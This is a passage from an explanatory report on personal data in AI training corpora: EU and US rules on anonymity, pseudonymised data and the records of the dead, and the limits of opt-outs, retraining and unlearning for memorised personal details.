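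The result can therefore change while the text stays the same. Identifying someone from a masked case file once took a determined person days in a library. By 2026, agents like the one Lermen and colleagues tested could attempt it for a few dollars, although they would probably identify few of the people in old letters. If a corpus includes the web address of the unmasked scan, identification takes one click, and the text probably can't count as anonymous while the scan is online.

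### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It decided that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it must be insignificant, and so must the probability that a user could obtain such data through prompts, deliberately or by accident. The opinion gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

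Developers can support a claim of anonymity with evidence on how they chose and filtered the data, whether they used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood attacks. VaultGemma's bound and Google's memorisation test would support such a claim, but the results from Diwan and colleagues would weaken it, at least for people whose details occur in many documents. Most large models have no such bound, so their developers would have to rely on filtering and attack tests.

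In a footnote, *VaultGemma* describes memorisation as a model's statistical ability to generate some of its training data, and rejects the idea that the model contains a copy of that data. The distinction matters little for the Board's test, which depends on whether people can extract the data from the model.

If a model is not anonymous, people may have rights over the model as well as the dataset. If it is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't cover its later use, even if the developer collected the training data illegally.

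### The same text in different hands

The EU Court of Justice ruled on coded data in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

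The court held that an opinion is information about the person who expresses it, and that coded data isn't always personal data for everyone. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the writers. The SRB's duty to inform the writers depended on its own position when it collected the comments, so it should have told them about Deloitte.

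For a corpus, this means the same masked letter could be personal data for the builder, who keeps the original scan, but not for a company that receives only the text. The argument is much weaker for a public download, because the recipients then include Pell's neighbours, her former employer and anyone with a search agent, and some of them could identify her without a key.

### The proposed change to the definition

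In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing its interpretation of the ruling into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Millendorf, a lawyer, reports that the draft would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. In essence, information would count as personal only for an organisation that could itself reasonably identify the person. A corpus builder that had deleted the original scans could then argue that, for the builder, the masked corpus was not personal data, even if a later user could identify people in it.

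The EU's data protection authorities opposed the new definition, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. Member states then removed it. It was absent from a draft of 20 February 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and from the draft of 21 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position governments adopted on 21 October keeps the current definition and adds wording to clarify pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes.

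That position is only one side of the negotiation. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb accuses the governments of "creating massive loopholes for AI" in parts of the text other than the definition. Companies could then have more freedom to train on personal data even though the definition stayed the same.

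### Public records and the dead

American law has no general equivalent of Recital 26. The rules depend on the type of record, who holds it and which state's law applies. Several state laws exempt publicly available information, though Hong and colleagues doubt that this exemption covers scraped datasets. The Constitution also protects the publication of public records. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a broadcaster was not liable for naming a rape victim whose name was in court records open to the public. Under the GDPR, anyone who copies a name from public court records into a corpus still needs a legal basis.

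The Supreme Court has also recognised that collecting scattered records can harm privacy. In 1989 it let the FBI withhold a summary of a man's criminal record from journalists, although much of the information was available in separate public files. Few people would have gone from courthouse to courthouse to assemble it, and a searchable corpus of scanned files removes that obstacle. But the decision interpreted the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies release, so it doesn't restrict a company that has already downloaded the documents.

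The two systems are more alike in how they treat the dead. The GDPR does not cover them, but it lets member states make their own rules, and Denmark protects people's data for ten years after death. In the US, the right to sue over an invasion of privacy generally ends at death. The main federal health privacy rule still applies for 50 years after death, but it binds hospitals, health insurers and their contractors, not a local history society. The US government distributes dead people's Social Security numbers to help prevent fraud, with restrictions for the first few years. This may explain why Subramani and colleagues found a list of such numbers in C4.

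Archives rarely record whether the people in them are still alive. Pell, whose birth year on the invented claim form is 1941, would be 85 in 2026. A cautious corpus builder could treat everyone as living until about 110 years after their birth, but many letters give no birth date. A dead person's file can also reveal details about living people, such as a child's name or a hereditary illness, which are still personal data in Europe.

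### Removal after release

People can use an opt-out form to ask Hugging Face to remove their details from FinePDFs. This can keep their details out of future downloads of the official version, but Hugging Face can't delete copies that other people already have. The GDPR requires organisations to tell everyone who received the data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The publisher of an open dataset may not know who all the recipients are.

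Anyone with an old copy of the corpus could use a published list of removed documents to find them, so Larson and Leach kept their list of positions private. Releasing a new version without a list helps only a little, because someone with both versions can compare them and find the missing documents.

A removal request made to one company may also not reach others that use its data. *EngGPT2* was trained on data that included about 95 billion tokens of Italian text from FinePDFs. It has its own opt-out for copyrighted material, but this applies only to future versions of the model. If Hugging Face deletes someone's details after the training, the existing model may still have memorised them. Dataset builders can at least process requests regularly, as *EngGPT2* notes is done with valid requests in updates to The Stack, a large dataset of program code.

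The only certain way to remove a document from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. Training *EngGPT2*, a fairly small model, took about 250,000 hours of processor time at an estimated cost of €500,000, so retraining for each removal request would be impractical. Borkar and colleagues also found that retraining without some people's email addresses could expose other people's.

Unlearning methods try to achieve the same result by adjusting the finished model, for example by training it to give the unwanted text a lower probability. It is hard to do this without changing anything else, and all three methods in the Hubble experiments failed to. The test was severe because the biographies had appeared so often in the training data. A model may retain almost nothing to unlearn from a letter that appeared only once.

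Passing a standard unlearning test may not show that personal information has been removed from a model, because the model may stop answering one form of a question and still answer another. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) cites a position paper by Thaker and colleagues (2025) that calls unlearning benchmarks "weak measures of progress". Companies can also block a person's name in a chatbot's output. This takes effect quickly but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and anyone running an open model can omit the block.

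Differential privacy avoids part of this problem by limiting in advance how much the model could differ from one trained without the record. If Pell's letter occupied a single sequence in VaultGemma's training data, retraining without it would change little. For Orrick's five sequences, the bound is too loose to guarantee that.
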